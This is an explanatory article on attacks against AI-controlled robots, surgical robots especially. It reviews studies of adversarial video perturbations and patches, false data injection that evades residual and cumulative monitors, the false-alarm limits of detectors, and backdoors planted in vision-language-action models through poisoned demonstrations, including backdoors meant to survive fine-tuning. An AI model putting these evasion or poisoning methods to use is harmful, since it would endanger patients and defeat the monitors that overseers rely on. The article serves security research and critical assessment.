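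The videos show that the robot can make harmful-looking movements in roughly the intended direction. But they are selected runs, and the study's tables don't give the instrument's final position in the steering trials. An average bias of a few per cent could come from a few large jerks among many normal steps, or the steering could be as weak as the average suggests.

### Would a supervisor notice?

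To estimate roughly how quickly a human supervisor would react, Jin and colleagues showed recordings from the robot's console to nine students from their laboratory who had not worked on the project. The students pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. The 27 viewings covered the three disruptive attacks on debridement. The team also measured how far the gripper had strayed from the path it took in an unattacked run with the same starting position.

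| Attack | Average time until the keypress | Deviation of the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 6.3 s | 11.7 mm |
| Per-frame | 1.8 s | 12.1 mm |
| Lighting | 5.2 s | 43.4 mm |

The students caught the per-frame attack soonest because the video slowed down. With the other two attacks, they tended to press the key after the gripper had drifted off the board or missed its grasp, so they were apparently reacting to the robot's movement and not to the altered picture.

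If the deviation grew at a steady rate, the lighting attack moved the gripper 1 mm off course in about an eighth of a second, faster than anyone can react. The fixed pattern took about half a second, which still leaves very little time to notice a millimetre's difference and stop the arm.

The researchers call this experiment informal. A surgeon who knows the procedure might spot a wrong movement earlier than a student. But the students had nothing else to do and knew they were looking for anomalies, so a surgeon several hours into a long list of routine operations may be slower. Two unattacked runs would also differ somewhat from each other, so the attack may not have caused all of the difference shown in the table.

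### Without the robot's own model

All of these results assume that the attacker has the policy's weights. Jin and colleagues ran two tests in which the attack did not match the target. In one, they computed the perturbations on ACT and applied them to π0 during suturing. In the other, they prepared an attack with the debridement recordings and used it against π0 while it sutured.

The fixed pattern did poorly in both tests. The lighting attack carried over from ACT to π0 when the aim was disruption, but had limited effect when moved from one task to the other. A likely reason is that the lighting attack is trained on the policies' training recordings, and both policies learned suturing from the same ones. An attacker with a hospital's recordings might therefore not need access to the hospital's model. An attacker with neither would be in a much weaker position, though two tests on one target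 policy are too few to show how much weaker.

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, tested fixed patterns on five methods of learning from demonstrations. Their simulated arm had to lift a cube, move a drinks can into a bin or fit a square nut over a rod. When the attacker had full knowledge of the policy, the fixed pattern cut Diffusion Policy's success from 100% to 47% on the cube, from 97% to 0% on the can and from 96% to 1% on the nut. The tasks that leave less room for error were easier to attack, which is consistent with Jin and colleagues' findings on suturing.

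One method, implicit behaviour cloning, seemed to resist the attack. Its success rate on the cube task fell only from 76% to 69%. The method scores many possible movements and picks the best, instead of calculating a movement directly. However, it could hardly do the other two tasks even with clean images, so those results don't show whether it resists the attack there.

Kalra and colleagues then tested each policy with patterns made for the others and found that transfer between two policies can be nearly complete in one direction and almost absent in the other. A pattern made for Diffusion Policy reduced the simplest policy's success rate to 1% on the can and 4% on the nut, compared with 72% and 64% under random noise. A pattern made for the simplest policy left Diffusion Policy at 93% on the nut, compared with 96% under noise.

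All five policies read images with the same network design, ResNet-18, which would make it easier for a pattern to transfer between them. ACT and π0 have less in common, which may explain why the fixed pattern failed to transfer between those two on the surgical robot.

### Printed patches on real arms

Most other attacks on robot policies use a visible patch, and only some have been tested outside simulation. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several published methods on three VLAs. (A different team altered the skin and retina photographs.) In simulation, one type of patch made OpenVLA fail at every task. The same method gave failure rates of 55% for SpatialVLA and 25% for π0-fast, a relative of the π0 model that Jin and colleagues used. These figures include failures that would have happened without a patch.

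The researchers then printed the patch and placed it in front of a real Franka arm controlled by π0-fast. The arm failed in 42.5% of trials. For comparison, two copies of the same model, in which the researchers had planted backdoors for another experiment, failed in 40% of normal trials with no trigger present. The printed patch may therefore have added very little to the failure rate.

Another method in the comparison, FreezeVLA, is designed to make the arm stand still. It succeeded in 60% to 95% of simulated trials, depending on the model. In surgery, a frozen arm would usually be safer than one that moves wrongly, although its gripper could still hold tissue under tension.

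More recent attacks need less information about the robot's run. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a patch from only the opening part of a task and left it unchanged for the rest. They report that it significantly lowered success rates in simulation and on real robots. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a search for a single patch that works across different moments, viewpoints and scenes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches meant to drive a policy towards a chosen action. One version is for an attacker who cannot inspect the model but can send it pictures and instructions and read the movements it outputs.

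### Steering with a person in the loop

Altered video has steered other robots more effectively than it steered the surgical robot. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) let human operators drive someone else's robot with a keyboard. Each key inserted a different patch into the robot's video that pushed the policy's output forward, backward, left or right. The operators reached the attacker's target in all 40 trials on each of four tasks. Three tasks were simulated: pushing a block, delivering a parcel by drone and moving through a building. In the fourth, the operators steered a real wheeled robot, an iRobot Create 3, through a room.

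In the simulated building, the patches shifted the output in the intended direction for only 66% to 70% of test pictures. The operators still succeeded every time because they could see where the robot was going and press another key. When the researchers left one patch in place with nobody correcting it, the block-pushing robot soon drifted sideways.

Yin and colleagues also had an easier objective than the one Jin and colleagues used on the surgical robot. Each patch only had to increase the average movement along one axis. Unwanted movement along the other axis carried no penalty and was left for the operator to correct. The steering formula of Jin and colleagues penalizes unwanted movement in any of the seven joints.

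The attack would face further obstacles in surgery. The robots in these tests moved in a plane and met no resistance from tissue. The patch covered a quarter of the picture, so a surgeon watching the same video would see it at once. The attacker would have to alter the robot's copy of the video without changing the surgeon's, and would also need a live view of the operation to guide the instrument. With that access, the small biases measured on the da Vinci would be less reassuring, because the attacker could keep choosing new ones until the instrument reached the intended position.

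Yin and colleagues also tried a more obvious method. They moved the target in the picture, noted what the policy did, and searched for a patch that would produce the same movements. This failed in all 160 trials. The policies had learned to reach a single goal, and in the block-pushing task, which they examined in detail, the policy made nearly the same movements wherever the target was. It had never learned to pursue a different target, so the patch could not trigger that behaviour.

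### Making a robot pick the wrong object

A policy that knows several tasks gives an attacker more to work with. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, made VLAs carry out a task that the user had not requested. They compared two outputs of the same policy for the same position of the arm:

π(altered image, user's instruction) and π(clean image, attacker's instruction)

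The attack searches for a perturbation that makes the first output match the second. If it succeeds, the robot behaves as though the user had asked it to do something else, such as pick up a different object.

Earlier attacks of this type used recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task. An imperfect perturbation, however, takes the arm to positions that are not in the recordings, where the recorded movements no longer help. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the robot under attack, noted the positions it reached, worked out what the attacker's task required from there and improved the perturbation. They repeated this cycle, concentrating on the point at which the robot got stuck, because a perturbation that produces a perfect final placing movement is no use if the gripper never picked up the object.

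Ye and colleagues tested the method mainly in two simulators, where some attacks changed which object the robot picked up. This is the closest result in this research to making a robot choose the wrong target. They report that the method redirected robots more often than earlier attacks did and was also effective on a real robot. The attacker again knew the model's weights, and each perturbation worked for only one pair of tasks.

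*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) distinguishes between specifying how a robot should deviate and specifying which object the attack should affect. Jin and colleagues' steering attacks specified only the deviation, as a joint and a direction. The foam cube was the only object to pick up, so no trial could have shown the robot selecting healthy tissue instead of dead tissue.

A surgical robot that follows many instructions would be a more suitable target for redirection. The gallbladder robot built by Kim and colleagues has learned to grip, clip and cut on command. An attacker might try to make such a robot cut when the planner has told it to clip, or grip the artery when it should grip the duct. Because the robot already performs these movements well, redirection could be more dangerous than a bias of a few per cent in one joint. Jin and colleagues' π0 policy also accepts written instructions,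 but they did not test this kind of attack on it.

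## Can an attacker falsify the robot's commands or sensor readings?

Yes, an attacker can do this, at least on a research robot. An attacker who can alter the numbers passing between the surgeon's console, the control computer and the motors can misdirect the robot without fooling a neural network. The robot doesn't even need to have one, so this kind of attack is also relevant to the teleoperated robots used in nearly all robotic surgery today.

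Control engineers call forged measurements "false data injection." Suppose a controller is holding an instrument at a depth of 30 mm, and an attacker subtracts 2 mm from the reported depth. The controller receives a reading of 28 mm and pushes the instrument forward until the reading returns to 30 mm. The real depth is now 32 mm, but a check that compares the ordered depth with the reported depth finds no difference, because both are 30 mm.

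When commands or sensor readings are falsified, as with the forged CT scans, the software correctly processes false data. A more robust network would not help, because the attack doesn't depend on causing a network to make an error, as an adversarial example does.

### Forged readings that agree with each other

The term comes from research on electricity networks by Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. A grid's control centre works out the state of the network from many meters. Some meters fail, so the centre checks whether the readings are consistent. Write z for the list of readings, x for the true state, and H for the table of numbers that gives the readings each state should produce:

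z = Hx + measurement errors

The centre finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings. What remains unexplained is called the residual, and the centre suspects a bad reading if the residual is larger than a threshold τ:

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

An attacker who knows H can shift the estimate by any amount c by adding Hc to the readings. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old one. If the true readings passed the test, the forged ones pass too.

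A hypothetical robot joint with two position sensors shows the same effect. The controller averages the two readings and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 1°.

| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.1° | 29.9° | 30.0° | 0.2° |
| 2° added to one sensor | 32.1° | 29.9° | 31.0° | 2.2° |
| 2° added to both sensors | 32.1° | 31.9° | 32.0° | 0.2° |

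Altering both sensors doubles the error in the estimate and avoids the alarm.

Falsifying sensor readings takes a lot of knowledge and access. In a study of power grids, Liu and colleagues note that the attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is hard to obtain, and control enough meters. In their simulation of a network with 1,122 meters, putting a chosen error into one quantity usually required control of ten.

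Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, extended the idea to feedback systems, in which a controller acts on each estimate and so changes the next reading. They derived the condition under which forged readings can make such a system unstable without triggering its failure detector. Their theory assumes a linear system, but a robot arm is only approximately linear.

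### False commands on the RAVEN II

Between 2015 and 2019, three teams tested false commands or readings on the RAVEN II research robot or a simulation of it. The earliest experiments, at the University of Washington, are presumably the hack that Amos mentioned. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (*To Make a Robot Secure*, 2015) interfered with the link between the operator's console and the robot while students used the robot to move rubber blocks across a pegboard. Twenty students took part, though some tests involved only a few of them.

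Three participants took 33 to 65 seconds to complete the task under normal conditions and 72 to 745 seconds when the researchers delayed the messages by varying fractions of a second.

The researchers altered the robot's commands by changing positions and rotations, reversing the opening and closing of the grippers, and inverting the movements of both arms. All five participants in this test still finished the task, adjusting to each change within 1 to 1.5 seconds. One of them seems not to have noticed the attack. Random combinations of these changes caused more trouble, including dropped blocks and emergency stops.

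The participants could adapt because they saw the real arms and corrected the errors they saw. A surgeon could do the same, but 1.5 seconds is a long time when an instrument is next to an artery. Bonaci and colleagues did not test false feedback, such as altered video or touch signals, but they expected it to be harder to produce and harder to notice, since the surgeon's correct reactions to it would cause the harm.

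The team also took full control of the robot, which executed their false commands instead of the operator's. They could make the robot unusable by repeatedly ordering movements that were too fast or out of bounds, which kept triggering its automatic emergency stop. An attacker could therefore use this safety feature to halt an operation.

In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered commands after the robot's software had checked them but before they reached the motors. On the real robot, this made the arms jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, too fast for any operator to react. In a few cases, the jump broke the robot's cables.

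Small errors in the RAVEN II's motor commands had no effect on the arm's position unless they lasted more than 64 milliseconds. The robot's controller compares ordered and actual positions a thousand times a second, so it corrected brief errors before they built up. Larger errors could make the arm jump in 2 to 16 milliseconds without triggering the robot's own checks.

### Malware that learns when to act

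In *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who waits for the most harmful moment. Their malicious software recorded the robot arm's movements and used a clustering algorithm to find places where the instrument lingered, on the assumption that the surgeon was working there. It classified quick movements between those places as travel.

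The researchers counted a moment as well chosen if the instrument was less than 10 mm from its target. In a simulated procedure with three work areas, about 3% of the moments the software picked were outside that limit, compared with 19% for a simpler method that acted whenever the operator's foot pedal was down. The researchers had no recordings of real operations, so they invented the instrument paths. A real surgeon might hold an instrument still somewhere safe, which would mislead the software.

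Once triggered, the software falsified the data used to give the operator a sense of touch. The simulator used a depth camera to calculate how far the instrument was from an object's surface, and made the control handle resist when the instrument touched it. With false depth data or a false reference point, the resistance failed and the simulated instrument passed into the object.

In these attacks, the attacker's software learns from the robot without changing the robot's own program, whereas Amos wrote of an attacker teaching the robot. Chung and colleagues ran the attacks only in simulation to avoid damaging the robot, and acknowledged that safety checks on the incoming data might catch them.

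### Checking data against physics

The motors and joints of a robot obey physical laws, so a monitor can predict what a command should do and compare the prediction with the data. Alemzadeh and colleagues built a model to make these predictions for the three joints that contribute most to the position of the instrument's tip. The model took about 0.011 milliseconds to calculate the effect of each command, and did so before the motors received it. With advice from surgeons, the team defined a movement of the tip as unsafe if it exceeded 1 mm within 1 to 2 milliseconds.

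They tested the model in 3,286 simulated runs with false data, some of which produced unsafe jumps.

| False data | Detector | Unsafe jumps detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's commands | Physical model | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| Operator's commands | Robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| Motor torques | Physical model | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |
| Motor torques | Robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |

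The physical model's main advantage was that it detected far more of the dangerous jumps than the robot's own checks did, and detected them before the arm moved. It also raised a false alarm in about one harmless run in eight. Its average accuracy was 90%, but accuracy is a poor measure of its value because most of the runs were harmless. The robot's own checks scored 84.6% even though they missed almost half of the jumps caused by false operator commands.

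A model that looks for sudden jumps can miss a small, persistent error. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, compared tests that judge each residual, r, separately with tests that add residuals up over time. One cumulative test keeps a running score S:

S(next) = max(0, S + |r| − k)

The allowance k is a little larger than the usual residual, so the score stays near zero in normal use. Suppose residuals average 0.1 mm, k is 0.15 mm, and an attack raises the residual to 0.25 mm. A test that reacts only to a single residual above 1 mm would miss the attack, but the running score grows by 0.1 mm at each step and reaches an alarm level of 2 mm after 20 steps. If the attacker holds the residual at 0.14 mm, just below k, the score does not grow.

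Urbina and colleagues tried both kinds of test on a small water treatment plant. Both tests raised an alarm when false readings made the controller add too much acid. Only the cumulative test raised one when the acid pump kept running after a stop command but reported that it was off. The researchers also found that an attacker who knows the tests can hide false sensor readings more easily than false commands. One likely reason is that sensors that have not been tampered with still record the effects of a false command.

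Such an attacker can always stay just below the alarm level. Urbina and colleagues therefore measured how much harm an attack could do before detection, instead of counting how many attacks a test caught. For a surgical robot, the equivalent measure is how many millimetres the instrument can stray before detection.

### Steps, ramps and noise

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of the RAVEN II addresses this question. It considers false data at three points: the position ordered by the surgeon, the torque sent to a motor and the joint position reported back to the controller. The team used two simple checks. One compares the ordered position with the reported position, and the other compares the reported movement with the movement that the motor's torque should have caused:

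residual = reported movement − (a × torque + b)

where a and b come from recordings of normal operation.

| False data | Does the arm itself go wrong? | More suitable check | Smallest tip deviation detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered position | Yes | Ordered against reported position | 2.85 mm |
| Motor torque | Yes | Ordered against reported position | 0.53 mm |
| Reported position | Only if the controller reacts | Torque against reported movement | 0.81 mm |

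"Detected" here means an AUC of at least 0.9, so the check ranks altered data above clean data at least 90% of the time.

False orders are the hardest of these attacks to detect, and the 2.85 mm limit is well above the team's 1 mm tolerance. The arm carries out a false order the same way as a real one, so the ordered and reported positions soon agree again. This attack would be harder to detect on a more precise robot. The 0.53 mm figure for false torque assumes that the controller does not correct the error, but Alemzadeh and colleagues found that it did correct small, brief errors.

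The team also trained a neural network to examine the data in windows of 30 frames, or 0.227 seconds. They tested it with three patterns of false data. A step adds the whole offset at once and keeps it there, a ramp spreads the same offset over the window, and noise adds a different random amount to each frame.

| Pattern | Smallest detected in reported positions | Smallest detected in commands |
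|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.14 mm | 0.29 mm |
| Ramp | 1.30 mm | None at any size tried |
| Noise | 0.03 mm (typical size) | None at any size tried |

A ramp is harder to detect than a step because the joints' ordinary movement is irregular. On one joint, the part of the movement that could not be predicted from torque varied by about 0.11° from frame to frame, or roughly 0.8 mm at the instrument's tip. A 1 mm step in a single frame exceeds that variation, but a 1 mm ramp spread over 30 frames adds only 0.03 mm per frame. The network combines information from many frames and signals, so it detects much smaller changes than the simple check does, but a ramp must still be about nine times as large as a step for the network to detect it.

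The commands come from a person's hand, which explains the last column of the table. A hand can't jump instantly to a new position, so a sudden jump in the commands looks wrong. A slow drift may look like the surgeon shifting posture, and added noise may look like tremor.

A ramp of 1.30 mm in 0.227 seconds is a speed of 5.7 mm per second. False readings that drifted at 5 mm per second would therefore stay below the network's limit but exceed the 1 mm tolerance after 0.2 seconds. If a controller followed those readings, the instrument could be in the wrong place before the monitor had reliable evidence of an attack.

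### Slow drift

Looking at longer periods is also difficult because the RAVEN II's readings drift even without an attacker, as the cables that move its joints stretch. Over six hours with a 500-gram load, one joint's reported position drifted 0.8° from the reading of an accurate external sensor. The change in each window was less than a hundred-thousandth of a degree, far too small for the network to detect.

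Zhang and colleagues added an hourly check that tries to distinguish cable stretch from tampering. Two other motors appear to share a cable path with the joint, and the difference between their positions changes as the cable stretches. If the joint's error grows but that difference stays the same, the check raises an alarm. It detected deviations as small as 0.65 mm. The check needs the external sensor, and the team tested it on only one joint.

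An attacker who knows about the check can alter both signals in the right proportion, as in the grid attack by Liu and colleagues. The residual then stays at its normal value, however large the false offset is. The attacker needs to know the proportion only to within about 10%, and could estimate it from public data. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), a study of a non-surgical robot, fabricated telemetry passed four statistical detectors in 87% to 100% of attempts.

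### The cost of false alarms

The detection limits for steps, ramps and noise leave out the practical problem of when to sound the alarm. A monitor that judges a new window every 0.227 seconds makes about 15,850 decisions an hour. If it wrongly flags 1% of normal windows, the number of false alarms is

15,850 × 0.01 ≈ 158 an hour

or one about every 23 seconds. Surgeons would switch such a monitor off. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the rate would have to be below 0.0063%, and the threshold would depend on the few strangest moments of normal surgery.

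AUC is not very informative about those moments. If one normal window in a thousand looked more suspicious than every attack, and the rest looked less suspicious than any attack, the AUC would be a nearly perfect 0.999. But a threshold low enough to catch even one attack would also produce about 16 false alarms an hour.

Zhang and colleagues fixed the RAVEN II monitor's alarm rate in advance and found no workable detection limit for steps, ramps or noise in the reported positions. This held at every alarm rate their data allowed them to estimate. The paper's abstract gives a more favourable impression, describing limits measured at an alarm rate acceptable for surgery and reporting that steps well below 1 mm are detectable. The sub-millimetre figures come from the AUC test, which does not fix an alarm rate.

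Requiring several suspicious windows in a row would reduce false alarms, but by less than if the windows were independent, because one unusual hand movement can affect neighbouring windows. Three windows also take 0.68 seconds, during which a false reading drifting at 5 mm a second moves 3.4 mm.

### From recordings to working robots

In the 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks by adding false data to recordings of a robot's normal operation. They used a model of the motors to estimate how the arm would have responded to false commands. When they set the size of the added data to zero, the detector did no better than chance, which suggests that it was not merely reacting to how they had prepared the data.

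The recordings can't show what happens after a controller acts on a false position reading. The controller would move the arm, changing the torques and later sensor readings, and those changes might expose the attack or help hide it. The recordings also come from teleoperation, but the monitor would matter most on an autonomous robot.

Experiments on the RAVEN II show that false commands can move its arms dangerously fast, and that telemetry alone gives weak protection against gradual changes. It is uncertain how far this applies to robots used on patients. Alemzadeh and colleagues chose the RAVEN II partly because they judged from public documents that its control and safety mechanisms are typical of surgical robots, but such documents may omit a manufacturer's additional sensors or checks. The RAVEN II accepted commands from any source, which Bonaci and colleagues thought was almost certainly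 an oversight in development and easy to fix.

Detection limits could differ on a clinical robot, where less cable stretch and more accurate joint sensors would make false readings easier to notice, but a more precise controller would make false commands harder to notice. Measuring those limits would require long recordings of real operations, including the abrupt but legitimate movements that cause false alarms. None of these studies had such recordings.

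## How does data poisoning differ from an attack during use?

False video, commands and telemetry do harm only while they keep arriving. Data poisoning lasts longer because it changes the model itself.

Training derives a model's parameters θ from a training set D of inputs x and their correct outputs y:

θ = the values that minimise Σ loss(f(x; θ), y) over all pairs in D

An attacker who strikes during use alters only the input:

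f(x; θ) becomes f(x + δ; θ)

An attacker who poisons the data replaces D with a corrupted set D', so training arrives at different parameters, θ':

f(x; θ) becomes f(x; θ')

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) uses the older terms "exploratory" for attacks on a finished model and "causative" for attacks on its training.

### Wrong labels, right labels and backdoors

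The simplest form of poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker changes an image's label, for instance from "healthy" to "tumour", but leaves the image as it is. Flipped examples contradict the correctly labelled ones. If one of ten similar scans has a flipped label, the model will learn to give the false answer a probability of about 10%, which rarely changes its prediction. The effect therefore depends on the proportion of similar examples that the attacker can corrupt.

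A reviewer who checks labels against images can catch a flipped label, but some poisoned data have correct labels. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) describes one way to make such data. The attacker chooses a class, takes videos that belong to it, distorts their usual features so that the model has trouble learning from them, and adds a fixed pattern. The model learns to rely on the pattern instead. When the attacker later adds the pattern to a different video, the model assigns that video to the chosen class.

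That pattern is called a trigger, and the fault it activates is called a backdoor. Attackers more often plant backdoors with false labels. In an example from *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), the attacker adds a yellow sticker to a small share of the training pictures and labels those pictures "parrot". The trained model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but classifies any picture with the sticker as a parrot.

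Training on such data amounts to learning two tasks together:

total loss = loss on clean examples + loss on poisoned examples

If the poisoned examples simply have flipped labels, a model can lower its loss on them only by raising its loss on clean examples, and vice versa. A backdoor lets the model lower both, because the trigger distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones. Clean data rarely contain the trigger, so almost no correctly labeled example contradicts the false association the model learns.

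This is also why ordinary testing misses backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) used a small white square as the trigger and needed two sets of test images, one clean and one with the square added. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can test only on the clean images.

| | Attack during use | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moment | While the model is working | Before or during training |
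| Access needed | The live data and, for a computed perturbation, the model's weights or a good substitute | The training data or a person who supplies them; for a backdoor, also a way for the trigger to appear |
| Who is affected | The patient whose data the attacker alters | Any patient whose case brings out the fault, wherever the model is in use |
| Persistence | Ends when the false data stop | Lasts until someone repairs or replaces the model |
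| Visibility in testing | Tests on clean data show nothing, because the model has not changed; tests on altered data can measure its weakness | Independent clean data can reveal a general fault, but not a backdoor |
| Remedy | Block the false data | Remove the bad examples and retrain from a trustworthy starting point |

For a surgical robot, the biggest practical difference is access. An attacker can poison a training set by contributing recordings, without reaching the operating room or its network. However, the poisoner acts months before an operation, so they cannot control the timing and, without a trigger, cannot choose the patient.

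### A tumour outline that moves

Poisoning could make healthy tissue a target without any trigger. In a hypothetical case, a model learns to outline tumours from 1,000 scans. In 200 of them, someone has moved one side of the outline 4 mm outwards, into healthy tissue. Nothing else distinguishes these scans, so the model can't learn to treat them differently.

If the model predicts the position of the edge and training minimises the squared error, it learns the average position. The edge then moves by

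0.2 × 4 mm = 0.8 mm

in every new patient.

Most segmentation models label pixels instead. The 4 mm strip outside the true edge is labelled "tumour" in 20% of the training scans, so the model gives it a 20% probability of being tumour. With a threshold of 50%, the outline doesn't move. If the attacker altered more than half the scans, the outline would move outward by the full 4 mm.

Honest experts also disagree about where a tumour ends, which blurs that threshold. Suppose their outlines scatter around the true edge in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If a share p of the outlines has moved, the model's edge lies at the distance d where

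(1 − p) · Φ(−d/2) + p · Φ((4 − d)/2) = 0.5

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table shows how far the learned edge moves.

| Share of outlines altered | Model predicts the edge's position | Model labels pixels, experts agree exactly | Model labels pixels, experts scatter by 2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 mm | 0 mm | 0.6 mm |
| 40% | 1.6 mm | 0 mm | 1.5 mm |
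| 60% | 2.4 mm | 4.0 mm | 2.5 mm |

An attacker could do more with fewer scans if those scans had something in common. Suppose one scanner supplies 5% of the collection, its images have a recognisable grain, and the attacker alters the outlines on all of them. The model may learn to use the grain as a trigger, moving the edge by the full 4 mm for that scanner's patients and not at all for everyone else, without anyone having to insert a trigger into the images.

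Developers usually test a model on scans they have set aside from the same collection. If a fifth of those outlines are also wrong, the test favours the faulty model. For the model that predicts the edge's position, and leaving out the experts' scatter, which adds the same amount to both scores, the average squared errors are:

- faulty model, edge moved by 0.8 mm: 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 3.2² = 2.56
- accurate model: 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.20

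New outlines by other experts would expose the fault if the developers recorded whether each difference was inward or outward. Over 100 scans, disagreements of about 2 mm between experts would partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.2 mm (2/√100) in the average position, so a consistent outward shift of 0.8 mm would stand out. The shift would be much less obvious in a score that counts inward and outward errors alike. A surgeon reviewing a single plan would be unlikely to notice it, since two experts could easily differ by more.

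### A trigger word on a real robot arm

Robots that learn from demonstrations are open to the same kind of tampering. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) tested this on an SO-101, an inexpensive robot arm, controlled by smolVLA, a small vision-language-action model (VLA). The arm had to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. Training used 320 demonstrations, called episodes, recorded by an operator.

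The researchers made poisoned episodes from clean ones by adding a trigger word to the written instruction and replacing the recorded movements with a single fixed pose. They then trained three models on the 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones.

| Poisoned episodes | Success with a normal instruction | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
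| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the trigger word made the arm move to the fixed pose and stay there. The arm failed in all 90 trials, even when the word came in the middle or at the end of the instruction. In every poisoned episode, the word had come at the beginning.

The top row is a control. The unpoisoned model had never encountered the word, yet the word alone cut its success from about 50% to 27.8%, presumably because the instruction was unfamiliar. The effect of one poisoned episode should therefore be measured as the fall from 27.8% to 6.7%, or from 25 successes in 90 trials to 6. Bühler and Schutera compare the 6.7% mainly with the 50% for normal instructions, which overstates the episode's effect. With one poisoned episode, the model's predicted movements stayed about as close to the recorded ones as before, so the arm still reached for the brick but usually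 failed to finish the task.

Each model had only 30 trials with normal instructions. With so few trials, a success rate near 50% is compatible with a true rate from about a third to two thirds, so the experiment could have missed some damage to normal behaviour, and so could a similar test run by a developer.

### Backdoors that produce a chosen movement

An attack can do more than freeze a robot's arm. Li and colleagues, whose *AttackVLA* comparison included the printed patches described earlier, also planted backdoors that made robots carry out a different task. They argue that backdoors work better for this than perturbations because the poisoned model can learn an action it didn't know before.

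The results on perturbations partly support Li and colleagues. In the experiments described earlier, Yin and colleagues could not make policies pursue a new target, and Ye and colleagues redirected robots only to tasks they already knew. A perturbation can only use behavior already encoded in θ, whereas poisoning can add new behavior. However, Li and colleagues did not compare the two approaches on the same goal. They scored the perturbations on whether the robot failed or froze, and scored only their own backdoor on whether the robot completed the attacker's task.

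One attack poisoned 4% of the training demonstrations with two triggers used together, an object in the scene and a phrase in the instruction. In simulation, three vision-language-action models carried out the attacker's task in 58.4% of trials on average. The rate was 81.5% on a set of tasks with varied objects but 28.1% on a more diverse set that had few demonstrations of each task. The phrase alone worked better than both triggers together, at 66.7%, while the object alone reached 46.2%.

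On a real Franka robot arm, the normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When the triggers were present, the arm instead picked up a piece of toy fried chicken and put it in a bin or on the plate, depending on which of two backdoored models was running. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher attack success rate with less poisoned data. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, four vision-language-action models (VLAs) completed the attacker's task in an average of 78.2% of simulated trials. An object triggered the attack, without any change to the instruction.

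The attacker in Huang and colleagues' study does more than poison 1% of the data. They assume someone who knows the model's weights, uses them to design the trigger object's appearance, and runs the fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to particular tasks. When they tested two earlier methods with the same 1% and ordinary training, the better one reached 15.5%. That is probably closer to what someone could achieve by only contributing bad recordings. The estimate depends heavily on the setup, though. Li and colleagues had reached 61% on one of the same models with 2% of the data poisoned.

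Even the weaker backdoors almost always made the simulated arm approach the trigger object. They tended to fail later, while lifting, releasing or placing it. An attack that only makes the arm reach for an object has failed if the robot tidies tables, but a surgical robot could do harm just by reaching for the wrong tissue.

Huang and colleagues used four tasks on a real robot arm, each with 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones. The trigger was a blue cup, and the attacker's task was to put that cup on a white plate.

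| Condition | Result in 80 trials |
|---|---|
| Unpoisoned model, no cup: normal task completed | 50 |
| Poisoned model, no cup: normal task completed | 48 |
| Poisoned model, cup present: attacker's task completed | 46 |
| Poisoned model, cup present: normal task failed | 72 |

The 72 failures are hard to interpret without a test of the unpoisoned model with the cup in view. An extra object might distract any robot, and this one failed 30 times without the cup. The 46 completed tasks are much stronger evidence, because a confused robot is very unlikely to pick up a particular cup and set it on a particular plate 46 times by accident.

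None of these robots worked on tissue, but the hardware tests show that an attacker who supplies a few bad demonstrations and controls the fine-tuning can teach a robot a wrong target. Amos's claim depends on this being possible.

### Does clean retraining remove a backdoor?

A hospital that obtained a general robot model would probably fine-tune it on its own recordings. If those recordings are clean, fine-tuning may weaken an existing backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained one backdoored model further on clean data only. The attacker's success rate fell from 86.4% to 73.4%, but the robot's normal success rate also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so the robot's reduced capability may explain some of the drop in the attacker's success.

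In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor to survive this step. They measured how much each part of a VLA changes during fine-tuning and found that the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce the movements. They placed the backdoor in the stable parts, then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a buyer would.

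Afterwards the backdoor still had a success rate of 91.0% in simulation and 79.8% on a real arm, compared with 38.8% and 36.6% for an earlier method. These rates measure how far the trigger disrupted the robot's normal task, not whether the robot made a movement the attacker chose. The attacker also has to control the general model before its release, which takes far more access than adding poisoned recordings to a dataset. A hospital's robot can therefore carry a backdoor even if the hospital's own training data are clean.

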